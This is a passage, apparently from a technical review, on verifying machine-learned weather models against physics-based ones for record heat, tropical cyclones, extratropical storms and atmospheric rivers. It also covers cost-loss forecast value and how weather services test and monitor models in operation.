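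Station measurements help show which ranking is right. Wessel and colleagues checked the 2022 forecasts at 5,778 stations and defined records by each station's own history. Compared with the IFS ensemble, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days and by 19% at 84 hours, when it is daytime over most land. WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. WeatherNext 2's three-day gain was 24% when measured against the HRES-fc0 analysis, so the analysis probably exaggerated the gain, but both learned ensembles still scored better than the IFS ensemble at stations. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble. All three ensembles missed more records at stations than in the analysis because stations also record local heat that no forecast on a 0.25° grid can fully represent.

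### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and other single records

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest broke national records by several degrees. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual places but had larger errors over the whole region and period. HRES was more accurate at short lead times, which was not the case in ordinary summers. Messori and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the learned models extrapolate poorly. But the learned models forecast the sharp drop in temperature after the peak better than HRES did.

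One event is not enough to distinguish poor extrapolation from other causes of short-range error. But the comparison with ordinary summers shows that the same models ranked differently in the same region during the heatwave, which a study of the heatwave alone would have missed.

For the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, the machine-learned ensemble GenEPS gave better probability forecasts than the IFS ensemble. Both ensemble means were too cool in the northeast, as averages of possible outcomes usually are during extreme heat.

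Learned models can also get the timing of a record right but its intensity wrong. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models forecast the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models made the temperature contrast across the front much too weak. High-resolution physics-based models produced a sharper front, although even a simulation on a 600 m grid moved it too slowly. The researchers suggest that the learned models were reproducing the typical speed of such fronts, which happened to be close to the speed of this one.

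### Removing extremes from the training data

A more direct way to test extrapolation is to control the model's training data. Messori and colleagues describe an early example in which a neural network learned to reproduce almost perfectly the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. When part of the system's range was removed from the training data, the network performed very poorly in that part.

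Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues applied the idea to weather in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024). A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the historical record contains no example. The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on all the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. For the others, they removed every tropical cyclone in Categories 3–5, the three strongest classes, from the training data, either worldwide or only in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested the models on Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023.

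All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the version trained without strong cyclones from any region could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Because the versions were meant to differ only in their training data, this is much stronger evidence of an extrapolation failure than a comparison between GraphCast and HRES. It also shows that a good average score does not rule out such a failure.

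The versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin still showed some skill at forecasting them there, so the network had learned from storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other machine-learned models because these learn in similar ways, but they tested only FourCastNet and one kind of extreme.

The rain in the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024 was a real-world test. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the wettest station and 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth. The storm brought roughly twice the highest rainfall in the training data for the region, yet GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. FuXi also forecast the storm but underestimated the rain. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training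 Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, attribute the success to transfer from similar storms in other parts of the world, which they call translocation.

Translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from weather in one region to another, complicates every study of local records. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in London in July 2022, but a global model's training data include many such temperatures in southern Spain. Forecasting a record at one grid cell may therefore require no extrapolation, so the good results of learned ensembles on such records do not prove that they can extrapolate. The greatest risk is an event with no counterpart anywhere in the training data. Counting local records cannot identify these events, because an unfamiliar combination of winds, moisture and temperature need not break a record for any one of them.

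### Weighing the November 2026 review

Messori and colleagues conclude in their review that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than machine-learned models do. On 30 October 2026 they searched for journal papers, leaving out preprints, and selected 73. Only a handful of these deal explicitly with records. The study by Zhang and colleagues is the largest of that handful, and most of the others examine one event each. The review's conclusion on records therefore rests largely on single forecasts from learned models trained to minimise average error.

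The review excludes the 2026 studies by Biegert, Wessel, Van Velthoven and their colleagues. Messori and colleagues know of conflicting results not published in journals, and they write that independent tests of machine-learned ensembles on record-breaking events are largely missing. Wessel's and Van Velthoven's groups have now run such tests, comparing models they did not develop.

For record heat, these newer tests should carry more weight than the review's conclusion because they compare ensembles with ensembles and count false alarms, and because Wessel and colleagues found the same ranking at weather stations. For cold, the evidence also favours learned ensembles, but it comes from a single year on a coarse grid, and there is no comparable station test. The review's preference for physics-based models is easier to defend for the strength of record winds. HRES predicted it better than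 single learned forecasts did, whichever reference was used, and the learned ensembles gave mixed results. Both groups' main ensemble comparisons used forecasts for 2022, before the IFS ensemble moved to its current 9 km grid, so repeating them with the newer version could narrow the gap between learned and physics-based ensembles.

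## Storms: track, intensity and structure

A forecast can put a storm in the right place but make its winds far too weak, and it can also misplace a storm whose winds it predicts correctly. Error scores averaged over grid points mix these two errors, so evaluators also treat the storm as a single object and measure its position, strength and size separately.

### Finding a storm and measuring it

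The method is most developed for tropical cyclones, known as hurricanes or typhoons in some oceans. It has four steps, shown here with settings that Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, used with the tracking program TempestExtremes:

1. Find possible centres. The program looks for low points in sea-level pressure where the pressure rises by at least 2 hPa within 5.5° in every direction. The air high above must also be warmer than its surroundings, which separates tropical cyclones from ordinary lows.
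2. Join centres at successive times into a track, if they are close enough together and the track lasts long enough.
3. Match the track to a real storm. Here, its first four positions had to lie within 500 km of the real ones on average.
4. Measure the distance between the forecast and real centres, the lowest pressure, the highest wind, and how far strong winds extend from the centre.

The usual reference is the best track, an agency's reconstruction of the storm's history, made afterwards from all the evidence. The IBTrACS archive collects best tracks from around the world. If a forecast puts the centre at 25.0° N, 80.0° W and the best track has it at 25.5° N, 80.5° W, the position error is about 75 km.

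Best tracks also have errors. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in the US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report*, explain that analysts deliberately smooth out short wobbles in a storm's path, so the best track can be 5–10 miles from a well-observed eye. The choice of reference matters more for intensity than for position. The best track gives the highest one-minute wind anywhere in the storm, while ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. A model can therefore match ERA5 closely and still forecast hurricanes that are too weak. Messori and colleagues cite a case in which changing the reference from ERA5 to best tracks reversed the ranking of models on intensity.

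### Matched samples and missed storms

If a model forecasts eight easy cases with track errors of 100 km and two hard ones with errors of 400 km, its average error is 160 km. If the tracking program loses the storm in the two hard cases, the average falls to 100 km, although the forecasts are no better. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) therefore compares models only on cases for which every model has a forecast, which it calls a homogeneous sample. This makes the averages comparable but drops the hard cases for every model, so evaluators should also report how often the tracking program lost the storm in each model's forecasts.

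NHC scores a forecast only if the real system was a tropical cyclone at both the start and the end of the forecast period. The scores therefore don't penalize a model for predicting that a storm will continue after it has dissipated, or for predicting one that never forms.

A comparison must also match when forecasts are available. NHC issues its forecast three hours after the nominal start time, before the global physics-based models have finished running. It therefore uses each model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength. This shift also removes some of the error from models that start with too weak a storm.

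NHC uses simple statistical forecasts as a baseline, based on a storm's recent behaviour and how past storms behaved. The errors in these forecasts show how hard a season was to predict. In 2025, the baseline's five-day intensity error in the Atlantic was 90% above its recent average, so a model with a larger error that year than in earlier years did not necessarily get worse.

One season is a small sample. The 2025 Atlantic comparison includes 59 five-day forecasts for at most 11 named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm share most of their errors. A few very bad forecasts can also raise a season's average error well above its median.

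### DeepMind's cyclone model in 2025

Google DeepMind's cyclone model ran in real time for the first time in 2025. NHC's final verification gives these average track errors for the Atlantic, converted here from nautical miles to kilometres:

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, ensemble mean | 49 | 77 | 123 | 207 | 321 |
| NHC official | 58 | 91 | 151 | 211 | 312 |
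| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 | 121 | 190 | 234 | 323 |
| HAFS-A, regional hurricane model | 84 | 133 | 198 | 269 | 334 |
| GFS, physics-based | 85 | 146 | 238 | 410 | 671 |
| Statistical baseline | 164 | 354 | 544 | 699 | 794 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

DeepMind's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's for the first three days, but the two were close after that. Its three-day forecast was about as accurate as ECMWF's two-day forecast, but this lead had disappeared by day 5. The popular comparison with the GFS, whose five-day error was twice DeepMind's, exaggerates DeepMind's lead over physics-based models in general because the GFS had an unusually bad season.

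The table shows average intensity errors for the same season, in knots (1 knot is about 0.5 m/s):

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, ensemble mean | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| NHC official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| HAFS-A, regional hurricane model | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| GFS, physics-based | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
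| ECMWF, physics-based | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Statistical baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

DeepMind's model did as well as the human forecasters and better than HAFS-A up to day 4. ECMWF's physics-based model was at best only slightly better than the baseline, even with a 9 km grid.

Results in the eastern North Pacific differed from those in the Atlantic, so results from one ocean alone are not a safe guide to the other. DeepMind's track errors in the eastern North Pacific were 27% smaller than the official forecast's at day 4 and 22% smaller at day 5, a lead time at which it had shown almost no gain in the Atlantic. But its intensity errors were larger than the official forecast's at every lead time, and clearly larger than HAFS-A's at days 4 and 5 (16.7 knots at day 5, compared with 12.0 for HAFS-A).

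NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's output as they worked, so the official forecast is not independent of it. The evaluators are not fully independent either. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) lists Cangialosi and Martinez among the co-authors of its paper on the model. However, NHC applies the same rules to every model it verifies.

ECMWF's AIFS does not appear in NHC's tables. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AIFS also had lower track errors than NHC in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2025, but no skill in forecasting intensity.

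### The 2026 season so far

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports preliminary results for 2026, up to 6 September, from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and a co-author of DeepMind's paper. Over the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together, DeepMind's five-day track error was up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and a consensus that corrects and combines several models was the most accurate. Franklin's comparison includes neither of ECMWF's models.

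These results probably describe mainly Pacific storms. Over the full season, the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, while the Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*).

Isaias struck Destin, Florida, in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab, which scored the ensembles' tracks with the fair energy score. This score works like the fair CRPS but uses distances on the map instead of differences in value. DeepMind's ensembles did best by a wide margin, followed by AIFS ENS and NOAA's learned ensemble. The physics-based ensembles came last, and they forecast landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late. Three days before landfall, DeepMind's ensembles predicted its time to within a few hours.

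The forecast was impressive, but it covered only one storm. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, warned against judging models by a single storm when he was NHC's science officer. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he names Hurricane Melissa as a success for learned models in 2025 but adds that traditional models did better in other cases.

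### Why general learned models weaken storms

Winds across thousands of kilometres of the surrounding atmosphere steer a cyclone, but its strength depends on a compact core that a 28–31 km grid represents with only a few points. Training on squared error smooths that core further. Suppose one of two neighbouring cells will have winds of 60 m/s and the other 30 m/s, and each is equally likely to have the stronger winds. Forecasting 45 m/s in both cells minimises the expected squared error. This forecast places the storm correctly to within a cell, but its peak wind is 15 m/s too low. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* attributes part of AIFS's track accuracy to smoothing.

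The training data add to the problem. ERA5's cyclones are too weak, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would still underestimate the intensity of real ones.

A correction applied after the forecast can recover part of the lost intensity. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that AIFS Single's peak winds in 2025 were almost 29 knots too low on average. They trained a second system on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 to predict this error from the forecast track, the forecast intensity and the wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. On the 2025 storms, the correction reduced the bias to about 2 knots and cut the average error by roughly two-thirds, to around 11 knots. The corrected forecasts' error was statistically indistinguishable from that of one of Google's cyclone models.

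For rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, the correction cut the error from around 70 to 23 knots. AIFS's forecasts therefore contain much more information about a storm's strength than is apparent from their raw winds. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) supports this conclusion, since even simple linear corrections extracted useful information from learned forecasts beyond what was in their starting data. That method needs no tracking program, so it cannot lose track of a storm. ECMWF's first version corrects only the single forecast, so cyclones in AIFS ENS are still likely to be too weak.

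### What DeepMind's cyclone model does differently

DeepMind trained its model on both global weather fields and IBTrACS records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model predicts a storm's track, peak wind and size directly, as well as the weather on the grid. It can therefore learn that a certain pattern on a coarse grid usually accompanies a 120-knot hurricane, even though no grid cell contains a 120-knot wind.

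The model needs data no finer than 28 km, and a smaller version that works at 111 km also performs well. DeepMind's researchers say it is not yet known how forecasts at this resolution can be so accurate. The ensemble grew from 50 members in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, which gives a better estimate of the chance of rare outcomes such as rapid intensification.

Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (June 2025) reported that its model's five-day cyclone track forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were on average 140 km closer to the real position than those of ECMWF's IFS ensemble, a gain of a day and a half in lead time. The 2025 results allow only a rough check, because they compare the model with ECMWF's single forecast rather than its ensemble. The gain at day 5 was about 1.4 days in the eastern Pacific, close to the reported figure, but nearly zero in the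 Atlantic, where the sample is too small to show whether the result was typical.

### Learned ensembles on 178 cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues, at the French institute INRIA, the insurer AXA and other institutions, ran the broadest test of learned ensembles on cyclones. They compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3 with the IFS ensemble on 125 storms from 2021–2023. They then compared the operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble on 53 storms from 2025. All the storms reached hurricane strength. Each forecast started about 12 hours before the storm's first wind record and ran for 15 days, with 49 or 50 members per model.

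An average position can mislead when an ensemble splits into groups, because the average may fall between them where no member puts the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues instead smoothed the members' positions into a map of probability density p and scored the density at the real position y:

score = −log p(y)

Lower scores are better. The comparison includes a lead time only if at least ten members of every model still had the storm, and includes only storms with at least five such lead times.

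| Comparison with the IFS ensemble | Storms scored | Share on which the learned model was better |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3, 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast, 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast (operational), 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN, 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

FGN's average score in 2025 was 0.93 lower than the IFS ensemble's, so it typically assigned about 2.5 times as much probability density to the storm's actual position. GenCast's lead in 2021–2023 corresponded to a factor of only 1.2.

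The scores leave out ensemble members in which the tracking program found no matching storm. In 2025, it found one in 79% of FGN's members and 66% of the IFS ensemble's. Chalumeau and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the forecasts or from the tracking. The test also covers only storms that formed, so it can't measure how often each model forecasts a storm that never forms.

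FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds relative to HRES-fc0 in the first part of the forecast, while the IFS ensemble's average bias stayed below 10%. Both learned ensembles also had too little spread in their maps of the strongest winds, whereas the IFS ensemble had too much. In the learned ensembles, stronger winds still went with lower central pressure almost as consistently as in HRES-fc0 (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88).

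DeepMind's cyclone model uses the same type of network as FGN but predicts peak wind directly. Chalumeau and colleagues read FGN's winds from its global grid, and those winds were weak. The cyclone model's extra training on storm records is therefore most likely why it predicts intensity accurately.

Learned ensembles did less well in TCBench, a benchmark by Gomez, McGraw and colleagues (2026) that scores forecasts one to five days ahead for storms that already exist. Chalumeau and colleagues note that NOAA's physics-based ensemble beat them on track CRPS. The two tests used different models, seasons and scores, so their results don't contradict each other, but whether learned or physics-based ensembles predict tracks better depends on which ones are compared.

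### Storm Ciarán

Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature contrasts, and their worst winds often come in narrow bands near fronts. Storm Ciarán, which killed at least 16 people in Europe in November 2023, is the best-studied case. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, compared forecasts from four learned models and several physics-based ones, all starting two days before the winds peaked:

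| Source | Central pressure at the end of the forecast | Peak wind ten metres above the ground |
|---|---|---|
| IFS analysis | 954 hPa | 34 m/s |
| ERA5 | 954 hPa | 30 m/s |
| Physics-based forecasts | 950–953 hPa | 30–40 m/s |
| FourCastNet (two versions), Pangu-Weather and GraphCast | 951–955 hPa | 25–26 m/s |

The learned models forecast the track and the rapid fall in pressure well, and on those measures alone they would have seemed equal to the physics-based models. But their winds were much too weak, even compared with ERA5. The coarse grid cannot be the whole cause, because forecasts from the physics-based system behind ERA5 had about the same resolution and did not have this fault. The learned models also blurred the sharp front that wrapped around the storm's centre.

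Forecasting winds that are too weak can greatly reduce estimates of damage, because analysts often assume that damage grows with the cube of the fraction by which wind speed exceeds a local threshold. With a threshold of 20 m/s, a forecast of 26 m/s instead of 34 m/s would cut the estimated loss by a factor of nearly 13.

*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that Aurora's peak wind for Storm Ciarán was about 7 m/s higher than the other learned models' and close to the IFS analysis. Aurora has a finer grid (0.1°), but training also mattered, since versions without one fine-tuning step captured the peak better than the version with it. This comparison comes from Aurora's developers and covers only one storm.

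### Windstorm Poly and the December 2022 cold front

A model with a fine grid can still produce an unrealistic storm. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compares the Norwegian machine-learned model Bris with the physics-based MEPS, both on a 2.5 km grid, for windstorm Poly. The storm hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023, five weeks after Bris's training data ended. Bris had a relatively good RMSE but missed important smaller features of the storm. Messori and colleagues note that these included the strongest winds near its centre. Bris's fields also contained fine-scale noise, which produced unrealistic gradients and upset the balance between wind and pressure. The study tested the early single-forecast version of Bris, so the result may not apply to the later ensemble.

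Learned forecasts of the December 2022 cold front in the US had good timing but too weak a temperature contrast. Such forecasts can have a lower RMSE than forecasts with the correct contrast but a timing error. Suppose the temperature at a station drops from 15 °C to −15 °C halfway through a day. A forecast that predicts the full drop three hours late has an RMSE of 10.6 °C over the 24 hours. A forecast that times the drop correctly but predicts a fall from only 10 °C to −10 °C has an RMSE of 5 °C. Evaluators can separate the two errors by recording when the temperature falls at each station and by how much.

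Learned models score better in studies with larger samples. Messori and colleagues cite a study of high-impact winter storms on the US East Coast in which learned models had an RMSE up to 20–30% lower than traditional ones and captured the storms' main airflows 7–10 days ahead.

### Atmospheric rivers

Forecasters measure atmospheric rivers, or narrow bands of moist air, by integrated vapour transport (IVT), the amount of water vapour that the wind carries past a line each second:

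IVT = (1/g) |∫ q **v** dp|

Here q is the specific humidity, **v** the horizontal wind, p the pressure and g the acceleration due to gravity. Air with 8 grams of vapour per kilogram, moving at 20 m/s through a layer 300 hPa deep, gives an IVT of about 490 kg per metre per second.

Learned models forecast integrated vapor transport (IVT) well at individual grid points. Lam and colleagues report that GraphCast's IVT error was 25% lower than HRES's at short lead times and 10% lower at longer ones, though they scored the two models against different references. But in a study of the US West Coast that Messori and colleagues review, HRES detected atmospheric rivers better than five learned models for the first four days. Aurora was the worst at detection, despite its low errors in the individual variables. Another study found that learned models forecast atmospheric rivers that were too small,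 too weak and too smooth.

Both results can be true because detection depends on thresholds. Suppose a program requires an IVT of at least 250 along the whole length of a river, and the real value is 270. The program finds no river in a forecast of 240, which is off by 30, but it finds one in a forecast of 330, which is off by 60, and this counts as a hit.

The detection program can affect the ranking. If its developers chose the thresholds and shape rules to suit physics-based output, a smoother forecast may not meet them even when it puts the moisture in the right place. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) used a different, open-source program and got nearly the opposite result. The learned models' atmospheric rivers overlapped better with ERA5's than those of HRES did in almost all cases. The learned models also placed landfall more accurately in North America, but not in Europe or Australia.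 Scoring against ERA5 may have helped the learned models. In one North American case, AIFS gave the best overall shape of the learned models but missed a patch of intense moisture transport into British Columbia that HRES forecast correctly.

Evaluators can test for this effect by repeating the detection with several programs, or with a threshold set at the same percentile of each model's own values. Chalumeau and colleagues used a percentile threshold for cyclone winds, and FGN still placed the strongest winds better than the IFS ensemble. However, a percentile threshold hides a real weakness that matters to anyone whose warnings depend on a fixed value.

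Comparing forecasts with direct measurements doesn't require the detection program. *West-WRF AI 2-km* uses 2,360 dropsondes, which are instruments released from aircraft, to check forecasts of atmospheric rivers. The learned model had a lower error in integrated vapor transport (IVT) than the physics-based West-WRF at every lead time from one to five days. For IVT above 750 kg m⁻¹ s⁻¹, its threat score (also called the critical success index) at five days was about 0.29, against 0.25 for West-WRF. Learned models can therefore forecast intense moisture transport at least as well as a physics-based model, although West-WRF ran on a coarser 9 km grid in this test.

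## Deciding how far to rely on a learned forecast in operation

A forecast that saves one user money can leave another worse off than having no forecast. To decide whether to rely on a model, a user has to weigh its misses and false alarms by what each would cost, and then check that the model performs as well in daily use as it did in tests.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C, and going unprotected when the weather strikes costs L. With a probability p of the event, going unprotected costs pL on average, so protection pays when

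p > C/L

A vineyard owner can heat the vines for €2,000 a night, and an unprotected frost would destroy €20,000 of grapes. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the owner should heat whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%. At 15%, the expected loss without heating is €3,000. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If frost occurs on only 5% of the nights with a 15% forecast, the true expected loss is €1,000, half the cost of heating.

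Relative economic value turns this into a score:

value = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E₁)

Here E is the average expense from following the forecast, E₀ is the expense without a forecast (the cheaper of always and never protecting), and E₁ is the expense with a perfect forecast. If frost occurs on 5 nights in 100, never heating costs €100,000, while following a perfect forecast costs €10,000. Following a forecast with four hits, one miss and six false alarms costs €40,000, which gives a value of 0.67. If heating cost €10,000 a night instead, the same forecast would have a value of −0.4, and the owner would do better to ignore it. Price and colleagues concentrate on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather because these are more typical in practice.

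The record-heat counts from the study by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues show how the ratio can change the choice of model. For every 1,000 heat records over land, HRES had 469 misses and 1,521 forecasts of a record, right or wrong. Aurora had 732 misses and only 380 forecasts. The table gives the total expense per 1,000 records as a multiple of L:

| C/L | Following HRES | Following Aurora | Never protecting |
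|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 621 | 770 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 925 | 846 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,230 | 922 | 1,000 |

HRES is the better choice when the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents is below about 0.23, and Aurora is better above that. Above 0.35, following HRES costs more than never protecting, because only 35% of the records it forecast occurred.

A single forecast gives every user the same yes or no, while an ensemble lets each user act at a different probability. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a learned system's single forecast of unusual warmth one day ahead had positive value when the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent was between 0.06 and 0.56. The system's ensemble had positive value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. The ensemble therefore helps users whose protection costs very little relative to the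 loss, because they should act on small risks that a single forecast usually misses.

### HRES and AIFS in cities

Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to HRES and AIFS in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*. In some Southern European cities, HRES was worth more where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, because it caught more of the extremes, while AIFS was worth more where protection was expensive, because it gave fewer false alarms. The better model also varied by city and between temperature and wind forecasts.

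According to the World Bank's *README* (2026) for the study's code, the test used five-day forecasts for March 2024 to March 2025 in South Asia and Southern Europe. In the main results, an extreme is a value above the 90th percentile, and ERA5 is treated as the truth.

Olivetti and colleagues also changed the cost-loss rule. The basic version treats every day separately, but a second missed heatwave day can do more harm than the first, and people may stop responding after repeated false alarms. They therefore added penalties for consecutive misses and consecutive false alarms. For example, if each consecutive miss caused twice the loss of the one before, three misses would cause seven times the loss of one, instead of three times. These assumptions often substantially changed the conclusions they would have drawn from accuracy alone.

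The study gives stronger evidence that costs matter when choosing a forecast than that HRES suits one kind of user and AIFS another. Nearly all its AIFS forecasts predate the model's operational launch in February 2025, and ERA5 may favour AIFS. The results also may not apply to disasters, because values above the 90th percentile occur on about one day in ten. Someone with access to both ensembles can choose a probability threshold for each and compare the costs directly.

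### Testing a model before use

A weather service can start by checking past forecasts against observations. NOAA's *verification metrics* page compares the physics-based GFS and HRRR with two learned systems, AIGFS and nested-EAGLE, the second of which has a separate domain for the contiguous United States. It scores each model on its own grid against conventional observations, using four start times a day throughout 2025, or 1,460 in all.

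Models can rank differently at a weather service's own stations, after its own corrections, than they do in a global average. In the wind test by Kocsis and Baran, statistical correction removed most of the IFS ensemble's advantage over AIFS ENS, and in the tropics it put AIFS ENS ahead at every lead time. The ranking of uncorrected forecasts is therefore a poor guide for a service that already corrects its wind forecasts.

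The next stage is parallel running, in which the new model runs live on the normal schedule while forecasters continue to base warnings on the existing system. This exposes problems that don't show up in archived data, such as late observations, missing files and forecasts that arrive after the deadline. ECMWF is now at this stage with AI-DOP, its prototype that forecasts directly from observations, and runs two versions every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km. During development, AI-DOP used fixed, carefully prepared data, but ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that in real time it has to handle gaps, delays, poor-quality data and changes in the observing network.

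Parallel running should also cover rare events, which may not occur within a few months. A service can add past cases, but these should include ordinary days and near misses as well as disasters. Otherwise, models that forecast disasters too often will score too well.

### Retesting after an upgrade

An upgrade to the analysis can damage a learned model that nobody has changed, as ECMWF found before its May 2026 upgrade. Three runs over the same dates separate the effects:

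| Learned model | Starting analysis | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Measures the current service |
| Old | New | Shows the effect of changing only the analysis |
| New | New | Shows whether retraining repairs any damage |

Statistical corrections also need retesting after an upgrade. The method Kocsis and Baran used learns from the previous 60 days, so for the first two months it would mix errors from the old and new versions. A service can avoid this by running the new version over past dates and fitting the correction to those forecasts before the switch.

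### Live scoring and Operational WeatherBench

Once a model is in use, live scoring compares each forecast with the weather that followed. The model cannot have trained on that weather, because it had not yet happened. But scores averaged over a long window react slowly. If an upgrade raised a model's RMSE from 2.0 to 2.4 °C overnight, its 90-day RMSE would be only 2.04 °C after nine days and 2.14 °C after 30. A daily plot of the learned model's error minus the physics-based model's would show the change sooner, since both models are forecasting the same weather.

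Brightband, a weather technology company, runs *Operational WeatherBench*, a public live ranking of learned and physics-based models. The company updates the scores daily, uses standard metrics and provides an open toolkit. The live ranking can follow models as they change, while the older WeatherBench 2 suits repeatable research because it scores forecasts for fixed past years. The live order can change from day to day, so anyone who cites it should give the date, variable, lead time and model versions.

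Another public scorecard offers temperature scores with and without a correction for steady differences between a station and its grid cell, according to its documentation, *How Metrics Are Computed*. The corrected score is fairer to a coarse model at a hilltop station, but it can hide a new bias that appears after an upgrade, so someone watching for faults also needs the raw score.

NOAA keeps a public verification page for the operational AIGFS, which runs four times a day and forecasts up to 16 days ahead.

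### Lists of known faults

Some faults barely affect an average but can mislead a forecaster on a particular day. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* lists several of them. The table pairs each with a suggested response:

| Known fault of AIFS ENS | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Extreme, unrealistic values on pressure levels that lie below ground, for example in the Andes | Ignore those levels over high ground |
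| Very small rainfall totals far too often | Count a forecast as wet only above a minimum amount |
| Cloud fields that look blocky after the start of the forecast | Check cloud in the IFS |
| Some windstorms weaker than in the IFS ensemble | Check the IFS ensemble before ruling out a wind warning |
| Gaps in maps of tropical cyclone probability, wind and pressure | Do not treat a gap as an absence of risk |

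The fault over the Andes can be mistaken for real forecast uncertainty. In one forecast for June 2025, the ensemble spread reached 8–14 °C in places because the 1000 hPa level was underground. The fault is intermittent and can start at different lead times, so a few forecasts without it do not prove that it has gone.

ECMWF also says in the guide that AIFS ENS handles temperature extremes more consistently and generally forecasts them better than physics-based models do. A forecaster might therefore give more weight to AIFS ENS for a heatwave and to the IFS ensemble for a windstorm two days later. These weightings need review after each upgrade, since ECMWF expects to fix the rainfall fault and is investigating several others.

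### WP-MIP

The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) supports, gives weather services a common test of forecasting models. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's design and first results. Eleven institutions have contributed forecasts from ten physics-based models, six learned models and three hybrids.

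Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts, starting every three days throughout 2024, and the project puts them on a common 0.25° grid. The three-day gap makes the cases more independent than daily forecasts would be. Each model starts from its own centre's analysis in one set of runs and from ECMWF's in the other. The project also scores forecasts against analyses from five centres, which reduces the advantage a model gets from being scored against its own centre's analysis.

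For temperature at 500 hPa, ECMWF's model was the most accurate physics-based model when each model started from its own analysis. The other physics-based models all improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German weather service's model then became indistinguishable from ECMWF's in accuracy. That service would apparently gain more from better starting data than from a better model.

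The learned models differed more in how they reached their scores:

| Learned model | Training data | Result for temperature at 500 hPa |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Japan and NOAA, all based on GraphCast | ERA5, then ECMWF analyses; NOAA also used its own | RMSE similar to ECMWF's physics-based model |
| ECMWF | ERA5, then ECMWF analyses | Lower RMSE than the models based on GraphCast |
| China | ERA5 only | Lowest RMSE beyond day 7 |
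| Germany | ICON-DREAM, a finer dataset from its own system | Faster error growth |

The Chinese model's low RMSE came from smoothing. Its ten-day wind forecasts lacked energy even in features about 8,000 km across, much as an ensemble mean would. The German model kept the most variability of the six, probably because its developers trained it only on three-hour forecasts. All six had too little energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km. A service that chose by RMSE alone would pick the Chinese model for the second week and get forecasts that rarely show a strong storm.

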